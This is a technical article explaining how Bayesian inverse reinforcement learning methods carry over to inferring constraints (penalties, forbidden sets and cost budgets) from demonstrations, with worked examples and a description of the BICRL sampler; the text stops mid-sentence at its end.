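# Applying Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning methods to the inference of constraints

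## Rewards, constraints and what a posterior over them means

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. Its Bayesian form returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of one best guess, and an engineer can use that distribution to estimate how badly a new policy might do if the best guess is wrong. Often, though, the reward is easier to identify than the constraints. An observer may know that a delivery driver wants to arrive soon and burn little fuel, but not which streets the driver is forbidden to use. Researchers call recovering such a rule constraint inference, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Some Bayesian methods for inferring rewards also work for constraints. Others still run but return a number with a different meaning, and a few fail. Telling these cases apart requires some definitions.

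### Decision processes and returns

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of landing in each state after taking a given action in the current one, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, and the policy's return is the expected discounted sum of reward along it:

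V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), modelled the expert's reward as a linear combination of known features, and a good deal of later work does the same. Write φ(s) for a list of numbers describing state s (distance to the goal, say, or whether the state lies on grass) and w for the unknown weights, so that R(s) = w·φ(s). The weights do not vary along the trajectory, so they come out of the expectation:

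V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted sum of each feature. It depends on the policy and the environment's dynamics but not on the weights. We can therefore compute μ(π) once and get the return under any candidate reward with a single inner product, which saves a lot of computation when there are thousands of candidates. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) points out that the features themselves can be nonlinear, so the linear form is less restrictive than it seems. In a finite problem, one indicator feature per state is enough to express any reward over states.

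Linearity holds for expected sums under a fixed policy. The best achievable return is not linear in w, because it is the maximum of w·μ(π) over all policies and has kinks at the weights where the best policy changes. Linearity also doesn't apply to the probability that a trajectory enters some cell at least once, because that probability is not an expected sum of this kind.

### Three ways to write a constraint

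Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a generic model of a car with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law limits speed to 100 km/h, and a particular engine limits acceleration to 4 m/s². The nominal reward, perhaps "minimise time to the goal", does not change. The constraint is the difference between the generic model and this car on this road. It may be legal or physical, since either kind would keep the same states out of the driver's recorded trajectories.

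A hard constraint names a forbidden set C of state-action pairs and allows no visits to it:

P( (sₜ, aₜ) ∈ C ) = 0 for every step t

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write the same thing as an inequality that must hold with probability 1 at every step. In a small discrete model, we can impose it by deleting the forbidden actions. This can leave a state with no actions, which an agent that must keep the rule has to avoid. For deterministic worlds, Scobee and Sastry therefore also delete the actions that lead to such states, and repeat until nothing changes.

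A penalty puts a price on violation instead. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, use the form

R(s) = (w_n + z∘w_p)·φ(s)

where w_n holds the known nominal weights, w_p the unknown penalty weights, and z is a list of zeros and ones that switches each penalty on or off (∘ multiplies entry by entry). One of their tests is a navigation task with four features: inverse distance to the target, presence in an orange region, presence in a red region, and not having arrived yet. The true weights are 1, −10, −100 and −1. The learner starts with 1, 0, 0 and −1 and has to find the two missing numbers. An agent with this reward will still cut through the orange region if going round costs it more than the penalties would. And since a penalty is only another weight on a feature, the return remains w·μ(π).

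The remaining form is the cumulative cost constraint, which charges a cost c(s, a) at each step and sets a budget ε for the expected total:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Suppose crossing a certain cell has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1, and discounting is negligible. A policy that crosses the cell on one trip in ten has an expected cost of 0.1, so it complies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that such a limit permits even very costly states as long as the chance of reaching them is small. With non-negative costs, setting the budget ε to zero restores a hard constraint. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) gives a method for recovering such budgets, which the demonstrator meets on average across episodes but may exceed in a single episode.

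Papadimitriou and Brown use "soft" for penalties, while Liu and colleagues use it for budgets, which causes some confusion. An agent under a penalty may violate a constraint as often as it finds worthwhile, but an agent under a budget may not exceed the budget however much reward it would gain, so it is safer to say which one is meant.

### Why behaviour does not settle the question

Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the inverse problem for control systems in 1964, and Stuart Russell brought it into reinforcement learning in 1998. Two years later, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. It also contains every positive multiple of each of its members, because multiplying all rewards by a positive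 constant doesn't change which policies are optimal. Brown and Niekum exclude the zero reward and these rescaled copies by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, but infinitely many rewards can still remain.

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) gives a four-state example in which the expert's behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous. The expert keeps returning to a state s₁, where the preferred action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The reason may be that s₁ is valuable, or that s₂ or s₃ is valuable and s₁ is the way to reach it. More demonstrations of the same behaviour need not resolve this, because several rewards can explain the behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues stress in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*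 (2026). Having only a limited number of demonstrations adds further uncertainty.

Demonstrations don't uniquely determine constraints either. Liu and colleagues draw one path around the middle of a grid and three different forbidden regions that are all consistent with it. A barrier across the middle row explains why the agent took the long way. Further barriers along the top and bottom aren't needed to explain the path, but they are consistent with it. If the reward were also unknown, an observer could explain the agent's avoidance of a place by either a constraint or a low reward. Most constraint inference therefore takes the nominal reward as known.

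### The Bayesian answer

Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping all possible rewards, each weighted by its probability, instead of looking for the one right reward. This requires a prior, a distribution over rewards before seeing any data. They suggested a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have almost no reward, and a Beta prior, with its mass at the two extremes, for planning problems with a few valuable goals.

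It also takes a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions if a given reward were the true one. Write Q(s, a; w) for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, under weights w. The Boltzmann likelihood is

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q(s, a; w)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; w))

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. The inverse temperature β measures the demonstrator's reliability. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfection. At β = 1 an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as probable, and one worth three units more about 20 times. So β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards: double every reward, halve β, and the likelihood is the same. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert is pursuing the reward, as opposed to exploring, and that the policy does not change over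 time. The second assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate choices.

Bayes' theorem then gives the reward posterior for demonstrations D:

P(w | D) ∝ P(w) · Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, w)

The transition probabilities are the same under every reward, so they cancel. The constant that makes the posterior sum to one remains, and it can't be calculated in all but a few special cases. Ramachandran and Amir avoid calculating it by using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of rewards that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points, in which the constant cancels. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, is still in use. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran it alongside a faster successor. Bajgar and colleagues replaced the walk with a fitted approximation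 to the posterior and trained it from raw pixels, which no earlier Bayesian method had done.

In practice, a reward posterior is a long list of sampled weight vectors. An engineer can compute any quantity for each sample and look at the spread, as Brown and Niekum do with policy loss. The resulting probabilities depend on the prior, the likelihood and the chosen β, and will be badly off if β is. The average of the sampled weight vectors is also a weight vector, and because returns are linear in the weights, a policy's average return over the posterior equals its return under the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir used this to prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises expected policy loss.

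A posterior over forbidden sets assigns a probability to each of the 2ᴺ possible subsets of N candidate cells, and each sample from it is a list of N zeros and ones. Averaging the samples gives the probability that each cell is forbidden. These probabilities are useful, but they are not themselves a constraint, because a probability of 0.3 doesn't specify whether an agent may enter the cell. Averaging also discards the dependence between cells. If exactly one of two cells is forbidden, and either is equally likely, each has probability 0.5 and a route through both is certain to violate the constraint. If the two cells are instead forbidden independently with probability 0.5 each, the averages are the same, but the route violates the constraint with probability 0.75.

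### From one constraint to a distribution

Scobee and Sastry supplied the likelihood that makes constraint inference a statistical problem. Earlier work by Chou and colleagues had reasoned that if a demonstrator could have earned more by passing through some region and did not, something there must have been off limits. This narrows down the possible constraints without saying which is most probable. Scobee and Sastry ranked them by giving a whole trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) the probability

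P(ξ | C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

where Z(C) adds up exp(β R) over all the trajectories that avoid C. The reward is known, so the numerator is the same for every forbidden set that the demonstration respects. All the evidence comes through Z(C). Ruling out attractive alternatives makes Z(C) smaller and the observed behaviour more probable, so the best constraint removes as much probability as possible from the nominal model without touching any demonstrated trajectory. One careless demonstration through a forbidden cell is enough to hide that cell from the method. And followed to its end, the rule would forbid everything the demonstrator did not happen to do, which is why Liu and colleagues write the objective with a charge for the size of the set.

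The output is a single constraint, the most probable one under a uniform prior, with no information about the alternatives. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown developed Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL) to address this. They presented it in a workshop poster, *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and then in a full paper, *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). BICRL samples a set of forbidden states together with the size of the penalty for entering them. The 2022 paper contrasts this sampling with prior work that produced only point estimates. BICRL also accepts partial trajectories, disconnected state-action pairs and imperfect demonstrators. Liu and colleagues list an earlier Bayesian framework, by Park and colleagues, from 2019.

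Papadimitriou and Brown followed with PBICRL, the preference-based version, which learns from groups of trajectories that a person has ranked from better to worse. Other work has moved towards larger problems. Zhang and colleagues fit a neural network to the constraint in high-dimensional robot tasks using only safe demonstrations, but they estimate a single constraint and don't infer a distribution over possible constraints.

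### Three routes

We can compare the tools on a problem small enough to work by hand. A demonstrator can take one of three routes, A, B or C, which earn nominal rewards of 10, 8 and 5 respectively. Each route crosses one cell that the others do not. Each of these cells is forbidden with prior probability 0.5, independently of the other two, so each of the eight possible forbidden sets has prior probability 1/8. The demonstrator knows the true set and chooses among the permitted routes with inverse temperature 1. An observer sees one choice, route B.

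There is only one decision to make, so the likelihood over actions and the likelihood over whole trajectories agree. For any forbidden set that leaves B open,

P(B | C) = e⁸ / (the sum of e to the power of the reward, over the permitted routes)

and for any set that contains B's cell the probability is zero.

The demonstrator took route B, although route A would have earned two points more. Either A's cell is forbidden or the demonstrator made a mistake, as people with an inverse temperature of 1 sometimes do, and the observer has to decide how probable each explanation is. The observer learns little about route C's cell, because a demonstrator with B available had little reason to take C whether or not its cell was forbidden. When someone else has to travel, copying the demonstrator may give up two points unnecessarily, but taking A may break a rule. The observer therefore needs a probability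 that each cell is forbidden and a way to choose a route from those probabilities.

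## Deciding whether to model the constraint as a penalty, a forbidden set or a budget

An observer who suspects that route A breaks a rule can model that rule as a penalty for crossing A's cell, a forbidden set that contains the cell, or a cost that counts against a budget. Each can explain why the demonstrator gave up two points to take route B on the observed trip. The choice affects which tools designed for rewards still work, and what a traveller should do on a different trip.

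### What each form preserves

A penalty changes the least. If crossing A's cell costs p, route A is worth 10 − p, and the return of any policy is still w·μ(π). Samplers, average rewards and policy-loss calculations all run as before. The trouble is that behaviour reveals little about the size of p. Suppose the observer knows that the cells on routes B and C are harmless. At an inverse temperature of 1,

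P(B | p) = e⁸ / (e¹⁰⁻ᵖ + e⁸ + e⁵)

This probability is 0.12 with no penalty, 0.49 at p = 2, 0.91 at p = 5, 0.952 at p = 10 and 0.953 with an infinite penalty. Even a thousand trips that all avoid A would favour an infinite penalty over a penalty of 10 by only about 1.4 to 1, so the choice between them depends mostly on the prior.

The difference matters when the task changes. Suppose route A earns 20 on the next trip. With a penalty of 10, A is worth 10, which beats B's 8, so the best plan goes through the cell. If the cell is forbidden, the best plan is still B. If each visit to the cell counts 1 against a budget that allows an average of 0.1 per trip, the best plan takes A on one trip in ten, whether A earns 10 or 20.

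For a fixed task with finitely many states and actions, a large enough finite penalty acts as a prohibition. The penalty must exceed the largest ratio of reward gained to expected violations that any policy can achieve. If a shortcut gains 2 points and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering the forbidden cell, the penalty must exceed 2,000. But another task can offer more reward or a smaller risk, so no single finite penalty works for every task.

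A forbidden set C makes the feasibility of a trajectory a product:

F(ξ) = Πₜ ( 1 − 1[(sₜ, aₜ) ∈ C] )

Here 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One violation makes the whole product zero, whatever the agent does later. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum whose terms are 0 or −∞, which amounts to an infinite penalty for any violation.

Feature counts can't rank policies that sometimes violate a hard constraint by how likely they are to violate it. Suppose one policy enters a forbidden cell ten times on every tenth trip and never otherwise, while another enters it once on every trip. Ignoring discounting, both average one visit per trip, but their violation probabilities are 0.1 and 1. Feature counts can still identify policies that never violate the constraint, because the expected number of visits is zero exactly when the violation probability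 is zero.

A cumulative cost is additive, so its expected total is a cost vector times the policy's feature counts, just like a return. The budget sets a threshold on this total, but multiplying every cost and the budget by the same positive number leaves the permitted policies unchanged. For example, a cost of 1 with a budget of 0.1 is the same rule as a cost of 10 with a budget of 1. At best, behaviour can identify the ratio of cost to budget. In an infinite-horizon discounted problem, even the ratio may not be identifiable, because adding k to the cost of every step and k/(1 − γ) to the budget also gives the same rule.

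*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fixes the scale of the cost by taking the budget as given and inferring only the cost. A Bayesian method can do the same by setting the budget to 1, much as Brown and Niekum fix the sum of the absolute reward weights. Without such a convention, the sampler will move among pairs of costs and budgets that define the same constraint. When the budget is zero, the constraint is hard and the scale of the cost doesn't matter.

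A budget allows occasional violations, which is a drawback in some tasks. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) studies a robot that carries an object on a tray and must not let it tilt by more than 15°. A robot that keeps the average tilt low can still drop the object in a single violation.

### The case for treating constraints as rewards

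Many methods for inferring costs work in three nested loops. The innermost loop finds the best policy when each unit of cost has a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The middle loop adjusts the price until the policy meets the budget. The outer loop adjusts the cost function to make the demonstrator look as good as possible beside the learner. With J(π, f) for the expected total of f under policy π, and π_E for the demonstrator's policy, the whole problem is

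max over c, max over λ, min over π of [ J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ]

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) observed in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that λ and c appear only as the product λc. If the set of candidate costs is a convex cone, and so contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members, the search over c already covers every λc and the middle loop can be removed. The three-loop optimum is at least as large as the two-loop one because λ can be set to 1, and it can't be larger because each λc is itself a candidate. The problem is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a reward made up of a known part r and an unknown part −c. Penalty weights of unlimited size meet the cone condition, but a neural network whose output must lie between 0 and 1, which earlier methods used to represent constraints, does not.

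They tested the simplification on five simulated robots: an ant, a half-cheetah, a walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum. Most of the constraints kept the robot out of some range of horizontal positions. They trained each method for five million steps on each of five random seeds. They measured safety as the share of episodes with at least one violation, and performance as the reward earned before the first violation.

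On three of four summary statistics, the plain two-loop version had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL, a standard three-loop method. Its reward was generally higher, though not always significantly. Hugessen and colleagues then added three refinements: a penalty for assigning cost to demonstrated states, separate value estimates for reward and cost, and periodic resets of part of the network. With these, the method earned significantly more reward than MECL on all four statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. Most of the improvement over the plain version came from the penalty. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the half-cheetah demonstrations broke the rule, both methods kept violations near zero.

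These results are good evidence that the middle loop is unnecessary for imitating a constrained demonstrator. They are weaker evidence that the two-loop method is better, because results varied a lot between seeds and the two methods used different underlying reinforcement learning algorithms, as Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge. Every test also took place in the environment that supplied the demonstrations.

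*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows when a penalty can fully replace a budget. Under mild conditions, the budgeted and penalized problems have the same solution if the agent also receives a suitable bonus for randomizing its actions, such as an entropy bonus, which makes the optimal policy unique. Without the bonus, every solution of the budgeted problem is still optimal in the penalized one, but the penalized problem may have other optimal policies that exceed the budget.

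In one of their examples, an agent in a single state has two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2, and may choose the better one at most 75% of the time. With an entropy bonus and no limit, it would choose the better action 88% of the time. The limit reduces this to 75%, which is how often the agent would choose that action without a limit if its reward were only 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). The limit is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 0.9 each time the agent chooses the better action.

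If the value of the better action rises from 2 to 4, the limit still allows the agent to choose it at most 75% of the time. With the old penalty of 0.9, the better action has a net gain of 3.1, and the agent chooses it 96% of the time. Enforcing the limit now requires a penalty of 2.9. The required penalty therefore depends on the task as well as on the constraint, so a penalty learned on one task is not guaranteed to enforce the same limit on another.

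### Two counterexamples

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved two negative results about replacing budgets with rewards. Both proofs use a world with one state, two actions and a discount factor of zero, so only the current choice counts. Action a₁ incurs one unit of a first cost, action a₂ incurs one unit of a second cost, and each cost has a budget of ½. A policy may therefore choose each action at most half the time, so the only permitted policy chooses each with probability ½.

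Their Proposition 1 states that in some budgeted problems, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has an unsafe optimal policy. In the example, an observer sees the demonstrator toss the coin to choose between the two actions and looks for a reward that makes this optimal. If either action earned more, the demonstrator would do better by always choosing it, so the two rewards must be equal. But when they are equal, always choosing a₁ is also optimal, and this uses twice the budget. This happens because a budget can force an agent to randomise, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy.

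The coin toss is still one of the optimal policies, so the harm depends on how the planner breaks ties. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result implies that a planner with an entropy bonus would choose the coin toss. Proposition 1 is therefore a serious objection to planning with an ordinary optimiser after inference, but not to the maximum-entropy methods that Hugessen and colleagues used.

Proposition 2 is harder to escape. It states that two tasks with the same constraints may have no shared penalty that explains the optimal behaviour in both. Keep the same world and budgets. In one task both actions earn 1, and in the other a₁ earns 0 and a₂ earns 1. The coin toss is the only permitted policy, so it is optimal in both tasks. Let ĉ(a) be the amount that a shared penalty adds to the reward of action a. The equal-reward task requires

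1 + ĉ(a₁) = 1 + ĉ(a₂), so ĉ(a₁) = ĉ(a₂)

and the unequal one requires

0 + ĉ(a₁) = 1 + ĉ(a₂), so ĉ(a₁) = ĉ(a₂) + 1

No function satisfies both. An entropy bonus doesn't help this time, because an agent with the bonus also tosses a fair coin only when the two totals are equal.

Neither counterexample applies to a forbidden set. Deleting actions leaves an ordinary decision process, which has a deterministic optimal policy. One sufficiently large penalty can also work for any finite collection of tasks. The difficulty with hard constraints is that demonstrations don't reveal how large the penalty has to be.

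Lindner and colleagues also ran experiments on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only to a limited extent. One comparison method was given each demonstrator's true reward and had to learn only a shared penalty, which is the usual setting for constraint inference. It produced unsafe policies, as did the two versions that also had to learn the rewards. In a driving simulation, the learned rewards usually prevented crashes, since a crash also lowers the reward, but they did not enforce rules that conflict with the reward, such as speed limits and distances to other cars. Violations became much more frequent when Lindner and colleagues combined the learned penalty with a new driving goal, and they suggest that the penalty was no longer the right size. Their own method avoids penalties by restricting new policies to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour.

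### Correcting the reward or inferring a separate constraint

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared two approaches. Inverse reward correction learns a term that, when added to the nominal reward, makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. The other approach learns a separate cost function for use in a constrained problem.

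According to the available guarantees, learning a correction needs fewer samples than learning a cost. For S states, A actions and an accuracy of ε, the upper bound on the number of samples grows as SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for a correction and as SA/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) for a cost, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for a cost is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 at γ = 0.7 and 100 at γ = 0.9. Upper bounds don't prove that the true gap is that large, but corrections also converged faster in the experiments.

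The extra samples are used to find which avoided actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's choice, as route A would have in the three-routes problem. The bound for costs also grows as the smallest such advantage shrinks, because a forbidden shortcut that saves almost nothing is hard to distinguish from an unattractive route.

In return, a separate constraint transfers better. Yue and colleagues give an example on a grid two cells wide and five long, with γ = 0.7. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 10 at the far end of the same side. A forbidden cell lies halfway along the direct path. Just before that cell, going straight on has a value of 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 and turning aside has a value of 2.4, so any reward correction below about −2.5 on the forbidden cell explains why the demonstrator turns aside. Yue and colleagues use −3, which lowers the value of going straight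 on to 1.9.

They then raise the goal reward to 20 and make movement unreliable in four cells. Going straight on is now worth 0.7 × 14 − 3 = 6.8 and turning aside about 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. A hard constraint forbidding the cell would still keep the agent out. Yue and colleagues proved that an inferred hard constraint continues to block any state-action pair that, in both environments, would earn more reward than the permitted behaviour but break the rule. The guarantee doesn't cover prohibitions that the demonstrator had no reason to reveal in the original task.

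Their experiments support this. On four 7 × 7 grids, they raised the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the rate of random moves from 5% to 10%. The corrections led to violations in the new environments, while the policies that used inferred costs reached zero cost and matched the expert's reward. Results were similar for a simulated half-cheetah after a 10% increase in reward and some noise in its observations, though with only three random seeds.

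Budgets fall in between. With a small positive budget on one of the grids, the correction remained safe when the goal reward rose from 1 to 1.4 and failed at 1.6, while the inferred cost was still safe at 2. A budget is thus robust to changes in reward, but not to changes in dynamics. In another example from Yue and colleagues, a cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8 once discounting is divided out. A learned cost of 0.85 rules out the direct path, just as the true cost does. Suppose that in a new environment the direct path reaches the cell only 90% of the time. Its expected cost is then 0.9 under the true cost, which is over the budget, but 0.765 under the learned cost, which wrongly allows the path. One could infer from the demonstrations only that the ratio of cost to budget was above 1, and the new environment required a more precise value. The theory behind these budget results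 also assumes that the demonstrator never randomises, which excludes the coin-toss world.

This only appears to contradict Hugessen and colleagues' claim that their simplification loses nothing in transfer, because the two papers consider different procedures. Yue and colleagues' analysis keeps the correction the same size in the new task, whereas Hugessen and colleagues propose treating the learned function as a cost in a new constrained problem and finding a new multiplier for it. That should work when the function is zero on everything permitted and positive on everything forbidden, because a budget of zero then restores the hard constraint whatever the function's scale. A neural network will rarely produce exact zeros, though, and with any positive budget the unknown scale matters again.

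Jang and colleagues learn a total reward, subtract the part that the task explains, and treat the rest as a cost. Their threshold is the highest learned cost of any demonstrated state-action pair. Doubling the learned cost also doubles the threshold, so the cost's arbitrary scale doesn't matter. In simulated tray-carrying, wall-following and wiping tasks, this method had success rates up to 72% higher than the next best method in new scenarios. However, one careless demonstration can raise the threshold, and their objective enforces the limit only on average over steps, although they aim to enforce it at each step.

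### The recovered set depends on the dynamics

Modelling the constraint as a forbidden set does not settle which set the demonstrations reveal. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who must not hit a tree. The failure set consists of the states in which the car has hit the tree. A larger set, the backward reachable tube, contains every state from which no control can guarantee avoiding failure under worst-case disturbances, such as wind. It therefore also includes states in which the car has not hit the tree but is moving too fast to avoid it.

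Qadri and colleagues proved that a driver who avoids the failure set has the same optimal policies as one who avoids the whole tube. A driver who enters the tube can't be sure of staying out of the failure set, so one who must never fail also has to avoid the tube. The tube contains the failure set, so avoiding the tube also avoids failure. Safe demonstrations by such drivers therefore can't show which of the two sets they were avoiding.

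They also proved that, under ideal conditions, a standard inference procedure recovers exactly the tube. The procedure starts with a learner that has no constraints and an entropy bonus, so it visits every state with some probability. A classifier then compares the states visited by the learner with those visited by the demonstrator. It outputs the logarithm of the ratio of their visit frequencies, which is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes. If the demonstrator visits everything outside the tube, the infinite region is the tube. That condition is hard to meet with a single task, but demonstrations from many tasks together cover more of the space.

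The experiment simulated a car, described by its position and heading, and a round obstacle. An agile version of the car could change its speed and direction sharply, and a sluggish version had less than half as much control. Qadri and colleagues collected demonstrations for about 200 pairs of starting points and goals, inferred a constraint for each car, and computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver. The inferred regions resembled the tubes. The agile car's region nearly matched the obstacle, while the sluggish car's was visibly larger. Much of the earlier research used agile systems, which may be why the difference had attracted little attention.

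The effect of transferring a learned set depends on which car is more agile. A set learned from an agile car is nearly the obstacle itself, so a planner for a sluggish car can start from it and compute where to brake. A set learned from the sluggish car makes an agile car avoid places where it would be safe. Qadri and colleagues also describe transfer from a moderately agile car to a sluggish one as overcautious, but this doesn't follow from their own ordering of the tubes. Every state that traps the moderately agile car also traps the sluggish one, so forbidding those states doesn't rule out any that are safe for the sluggish car.

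Perfect demonstrations have the same likelihood under any two forbidden sets that share a backward reachable tube, so the ratio of the sets' posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their prior probabilities, however many demonstrations the observer collects under the same dynamics. Demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics can distinguish the two sets. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one set per vehicle and keeping only the states that appear in all of them, but they have not tested this.

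### Which form suits which use

A penalty is the right model when a large enough benefit can justify a violation. A delivery firm that pays for each damaged lawn can reasonably let a driver cross one if doing so saves enough time. The firm can also average over its uncertainty, because a 30% chance of a penalty of 10 lowers the expected return as much as a certain penalty of 3. A penalty is also adequate for reproducing a demonstrator's behaviour on the same task in the same environment, where Hugessen and colleagues' results apply and methods for inferring rewards can be used unchanged.

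If the rule is absolute and the task may change, the constraint should be a forbidden set during planning, although the inference can still use penalties. For example, an engineer who runs BICRL can keep the forbidden set from each sample and discard the penalty size, which the demonstrations barely determine and which would affect any bound computed from the samples.

Budgets suit limits that are averages, such as emissions per month or wear per thousand trips. The engineer should know the budget in advance, or fix it by convention and interpret the costs relative to it. A budget is a poor substitute for a rule that every trip must obey. The engineer should also recheck an inferred budget whenever the dynamics change.

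Forbidden sets also need care when the dynamics change. Before applying a learned set to a more agile machine, an engineer should check how much of it comes from the old machine's stopping distance rather than from the obstacle itself.

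## Drawing samples of constraints from demonstrations

The three-routes problem has only eight possible forbidden sets, so an observer can list them all and apply Bayes' theorem by hand. A 9 × 9 grid has 2⁸¹, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so the observer has to sample from the posterior, as Ramachandran and Amir did for rewards. The small problem is worth solving first because it gives exact answers to compare with a sampler's output.

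### The three routes by direct calculation

The four sets that contain B's cell have a likelihood of zero. For the other four, dividing the top and bottom of the likelihood by e⁸ leaves a term of e² = 7.389 for route A, 1 for B and e⁻³ = 0.0498 for C:

P(B | nothing forbidden) = 1 / (7.389 + 1 + 0.0498) = 0.1185

P(B | C forbidden) = 1 / (7.389 + 1) = 0.1192

P(B | A forbidden) = 1 / (1 + 0.0498) = 0.9526

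P(B | A and C forbidden) = 1

All the sets have the same prior probability, so dividing these numbers by their sum, 2.190, gives posterior probabilities of 0.054, 0.054, 0.435 and 0.457. Adding up the posterior probabilities of the sets that contain each cell gives a probability of 0.89 that A's cell is forbidden, 0 for B's and 0.51 for C's.

One trip by route B is strong evidence that A's cell is forbidden, but almost no evidence about C. After ten such trips, A's cell is almost certainly forbidden, while the probability that C is forbidden has reached only 0.62. It takes 61 trips to reach 0.95. A more reliable demonstrator, with an inverse temperature of 2, would need to make about 1,190 trips to reach the same probability, because it would hardly ever take C even if C were allowed.

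The prior also matters. If each cell had a prior probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, one trip by B would leave A at 0.47 and C at 0.10. The observer would be unsure whether the demonstrator obeyed a rule or made a mistake.

### The sampler for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk and most of its descendants repeat four steps:

1. Propose new weights w′ by changing the current weights w slightly.
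2. Solve the decision problem again under w′, to find the optimal return Q(s, a; w′) of each action in each state.
3. Use these values to compute the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, and multiply by the prior.
4. Accept w′ with probability min(1, P(D | w′)P(w′) / P(D | w)P(w)). Otherwise stay at w and count it again.

Counting w again after a rejection makes the chain spend the right share of its time at each point. The engineer usually throws away the early samples, which still depend on where the chain started. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes either the most probable reward or the average reward from such a chain.

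Most of the computation is in the second step. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a sampler may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. PolicyWalk avoids some of this work by checking whether the current policy is still optimal under the new reward and planning again only if it isn't. Choosing the size of the proposed changes is also difficult, because the chain rejects most large changes and small ones produce a long run of nearly identical samples.

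The likelihood is a product with one factor for each demonstrated state-action pair, so the sampler doesn't need complete trajectories, or even pairs that are adjacent in time. Brown and Niekum count this among the advantages of the Bayesian approach.

### What BICRL changes

BICRL uses the same loop, but each sample is a forbidden set C paired with a penalty λ. A proposal adds one state to the set, removes one, or changes the penalty slightly.

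Papadimitriou and Brown give pseudocode for PBICRL, a closely related sampler with a separate penalty for each feature. At each iteration, the sampler chooses a feature at random. It usually flips that feature's indicator, but at regular intervals it instead adds a Gaussian random number to the feature's penalty. It accepts any change that raises the likelihood, and accepts a change that lowers it with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. This acceptance rule has no prior term, which amounts to assuming a flat prior.

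Suppose the chain is at {C} in the three-route example, with the hard likelihoods above. Flipping A's indicator gives {A, C}, whose likelihood is 8.4 times as high, so the chain moves there. If it next proposes to add B, it stays at {A, C} and counts that set again, because {A, B, C} has zero likelihood. From {A, C}, it would accept a move to {A} with probability 0.953 and a move back to {C} with probability 0.119. Over a long run, it spends 43.5% of its time at {A} and 45.7% at {A, C}, which matches the direct calculation.

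For tasks with several steps, Liu and colleagues describe BICRL's likelihood in terms of soft values, which assume that the demonstrator will go on making noisy choices in the future. With a finite penalty, the equations are

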